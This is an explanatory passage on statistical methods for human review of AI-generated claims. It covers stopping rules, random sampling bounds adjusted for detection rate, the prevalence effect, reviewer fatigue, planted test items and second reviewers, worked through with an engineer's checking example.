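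Another approach is to estimate the total number of relevant studies in advance. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of a researcher who reads 100 random studies out of 10,000, finds five relevant ones, estimates that there are 500 in total, and stops screening after finding that many. This estimate is very imprecise, since the 95% interval for the true total runs from about 160 to 1,130.

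Researchers have no agreed rule for when to stop checking, and they often don't report the one they used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* looked at 96 reviews in which software had excluded some records that nobody read. In 57 of them, the researchers didn't say how they had decided when to stop.

These rules all aim to find most of the relevant documents, but sometimes a few are enough to settle the question. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested a rule for reviews of medical tests. It stops screening once the 95% interval for a test's accuracy lies entirely above or below the level that matters. For sensitivity (here, the share of sick patients the test detects), the rule stopped after 26% of the documents on average, and the conclusion matched the one from all the evidence 93% of the time. On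 this measure, it did not improve on one version of the knee rule, which stopped after 25% and matched 98% of the time.

The same researchers also proposed weighing the value of the next document against the time it takes to read. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a report still contains a serious error, and that catching it would save the city $20,000. If there is an error, checking the next claim has a 10% chance of revealing it. Checking that claim is then worth 0.05 × 0.10 × $20,000, or $100, which is far more than two minutes of her time is worth. The rule in Fletcher and Stevenson's (2026) *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* would give only $5, because it multiplies the chance of finding an error (0.5%) by the value of knowing the truth for certain ($1,000). Both figures already include the 5%, so the rule counts it twice and can stop a search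 too early.

When to stop checking also depends on what the engineer does with an error. She can stop at the first serious one if it means the whole report goes back, but she needs to continue if she has to fix the report herself.

### Sampling what nobody checked

The best protection against a bad ranking is to check a random sample of the claims nobody has looked at. Zhang found that once continuous active learning turned up few new relevant documents, sampling the remaining documents gave accurate estimates of how many relevant ones there were.

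Suppose the engineer checks n random claims from the many that remain and finds no errors. If a share p of the claims were wrong and she noticed every error, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 claims, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.

But she doesn't notice every error. If she detects a share d of them, the chance that a random claim is both wrong and flagged is only p × d, so the bound becomes

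p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

| Detection rate | Upper bound after 300 claims with no error found | Claims needed for a 1% bound | Reports of 40 claims with an error, at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 | 33% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 400 | 41% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 600 | 55% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 750 | 63% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. Even a 1% error rate would leave a third of the reports with at least one wrong claim. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had only AI explanations flagged about 40% of wrong answers, which is the rate in the bottom row. If a department advertised a 1% bound based on such checks, the bound would be too low by a factor of 2.5.

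The detection rate is itself an estimate. If the engineer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, her measured rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 87%. If her true rate were 59%, the bound after 300 claims would be 1.7%.

She may also miss one kind of error almost every time, which a single detection rate would not show. If the checker picks the passages as well as the ranking, she may see only the paragraph that seems to support the 40% claim, and her detection rate for that error could be close to zero. She would then find few or no such errors, however large the sample was. She should therefore check at least part of the sample against the full sources. This takes a long time because randomly chosen claims rarely share a source. At 13 minutes each, 300 claims from 300 different sources would take 65 hours. Sixty claims would take 13 hours, but finding no errors in them would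 give an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate, even if she noticed every error.

Random sampling doesn't work for a single report. If one of 40 claims is wrong, the engineer would have to check 38 of them to have a 95% chance of including the wrong one.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Checkers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and have documented it in people searching medical scans for disease or baggage X-rays for weapons. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those. As this share rose, they missed a smaller proportion of the cancerous cells but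 raised more false alarms.

The students knew the share in advance, and their behaviour was partly sensible. In signal detection theory, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

With p at 10% and the engineer's d′ of 1.8, this comes to 1.2. At that setting she would flag 37% of the wrong claims and 2% of the correct ones, and her accuracy would rise from 88% to 92%. If the department rewards her for overall accuracy, it encourages her to miss most of the wrong claims.

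Results from relevance judging are less clear. *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (Smucker and Jethani, 2010) found that people judged relevance differently depending on how many of the results were relevant. *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour* (Jethani) compared sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents were relevant. People made the most mistakes at 90% and the fewest at 50%, but the difference between 10% and 50% was not significant. Cormack and Grossman mention studies in which people who saw a higher share of relevant documents became less likely to call a document relevant, the opposite of what happens with scans and baggage. So we can't assume that claim checkers will behave like baggage screeners.

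The experiments on AI output described earlier don't show whether the prevalence effect applies to claims, because their error rates were far higher than a reviewer would normally see, from about 30% in the one by Irons and colleagues to 50% in several others. If the effect does apply, detection rates will be lower in real work than in those experiments. Two in five claims at the top of the engineer's ranked list are wrong, compared with at most one in 40 in the random sample from the remainder, so she would also miss a larger share of the errors in the sample. The bound depends on the detection rate in the sample, and a rate measured at the top of the list would be too high.

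### Fatigue

Approving one item after another may also make people careless, a problem known as approval fatigue. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) found that relevance judges became less consistent. Tiredness could explain this, but so could a gradual change in what the judges counted as relevant, and inconsistent judges don't necessarily approve too much. The effect of file order that Fregnan and colleagues found in code review is closer to approval fatigue, but their reviewers had only five files to read.

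*Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* names fatigue as a likely source of mistakes in manual screening but does not measure it. The department could measure it in its own reviewers by planting known errors throughout a session and comparing how many they catch in the first and last hours.

### Known test items

Known test items are claims whose correct verdict the department already has. They measure the detection rate, and they can also change it. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a website where users compete to label medical images. One image in three was a test item, and people learned the right answer after judging it. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the other images. They appeared in 20% of the test items in some contests and in 50% in others.

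With the balanced test items, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, which looks like a change in the response criterion. Using test items also takes time. If one in three of the engineer's items were a test, checking 1,000 claims would mean 500 extra judgements, or nearly 15 hours at her speed with passages. Somebody has to write realistic errors too, and if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured detection rate will be too high.

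Epping and colleagues got a better result by asking people how likely each image was to show a cancerous cell, rather than for a yes or no. They used the test items to correct each person's estimates, averaged nine people's estimates for each image, and then corrected the average. This method missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy ones. A majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The second correction was essential, because correcting only the individual estimates raised each person's miss rate to around 60%. Few departments could afford to have nine people review each claim.

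### Second reviewers

A second reviewer seems the obvious remedy, but its value depends on how good the reviewers are. If each of three reviewers independently detects an error with probability q, the chance that at least two of them do is

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If three reviewers each detected 70% of errors, as the engineer does, a majority vote would detect 78%. If each detected less than 50%, a majority vote would detect even fewer errors than one reviewer. This happened with the blood cells at 10% prevalence, where a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. The department could instead follow up any claim that either of two reviewers flags. Two engineers who each detected 70% of errors independently would together detect 91%, but they would also flag 19% of the correct claims, compared with 10% for one engineer. In practice, they would probably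 detect less than 91% because they would miss some of the same errors, particularly if they had the same passages.

Double review also takes a lot of time. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) studied software that contains calls to AI models. Two of the researchers independently checked the output of AI agents, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers made 17,428 judgements in the first two stages, although they checked only a sample of the output from the two largest steps. At 30 seconds each, those judgements would take 145 hours.

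Getting a second opinion only where the first reviewer disagrees with the software takes much less work than having everything reviewed twice. Cormack and Grossman simulated this on 49 topics in a collection of news and other documents, using stored judgements by professional assessors. With continuous active learning, the first reviewer saw 94% of the relevant documents but recognised only enough of them to reach 55% recall. A second opinion on the disagreements raised recall to 64% without lowering precision, and took about 750 judgements per topic on top of nearly 23,000.

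In the engineer's case, a second reviewer would recheck claims that she accepted but the checker ranked as suspicious, and claims that she flagged but the checker rated as fine. This would miss any wrong claim that both accepted, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of the claims both accepted, with the full sources open.
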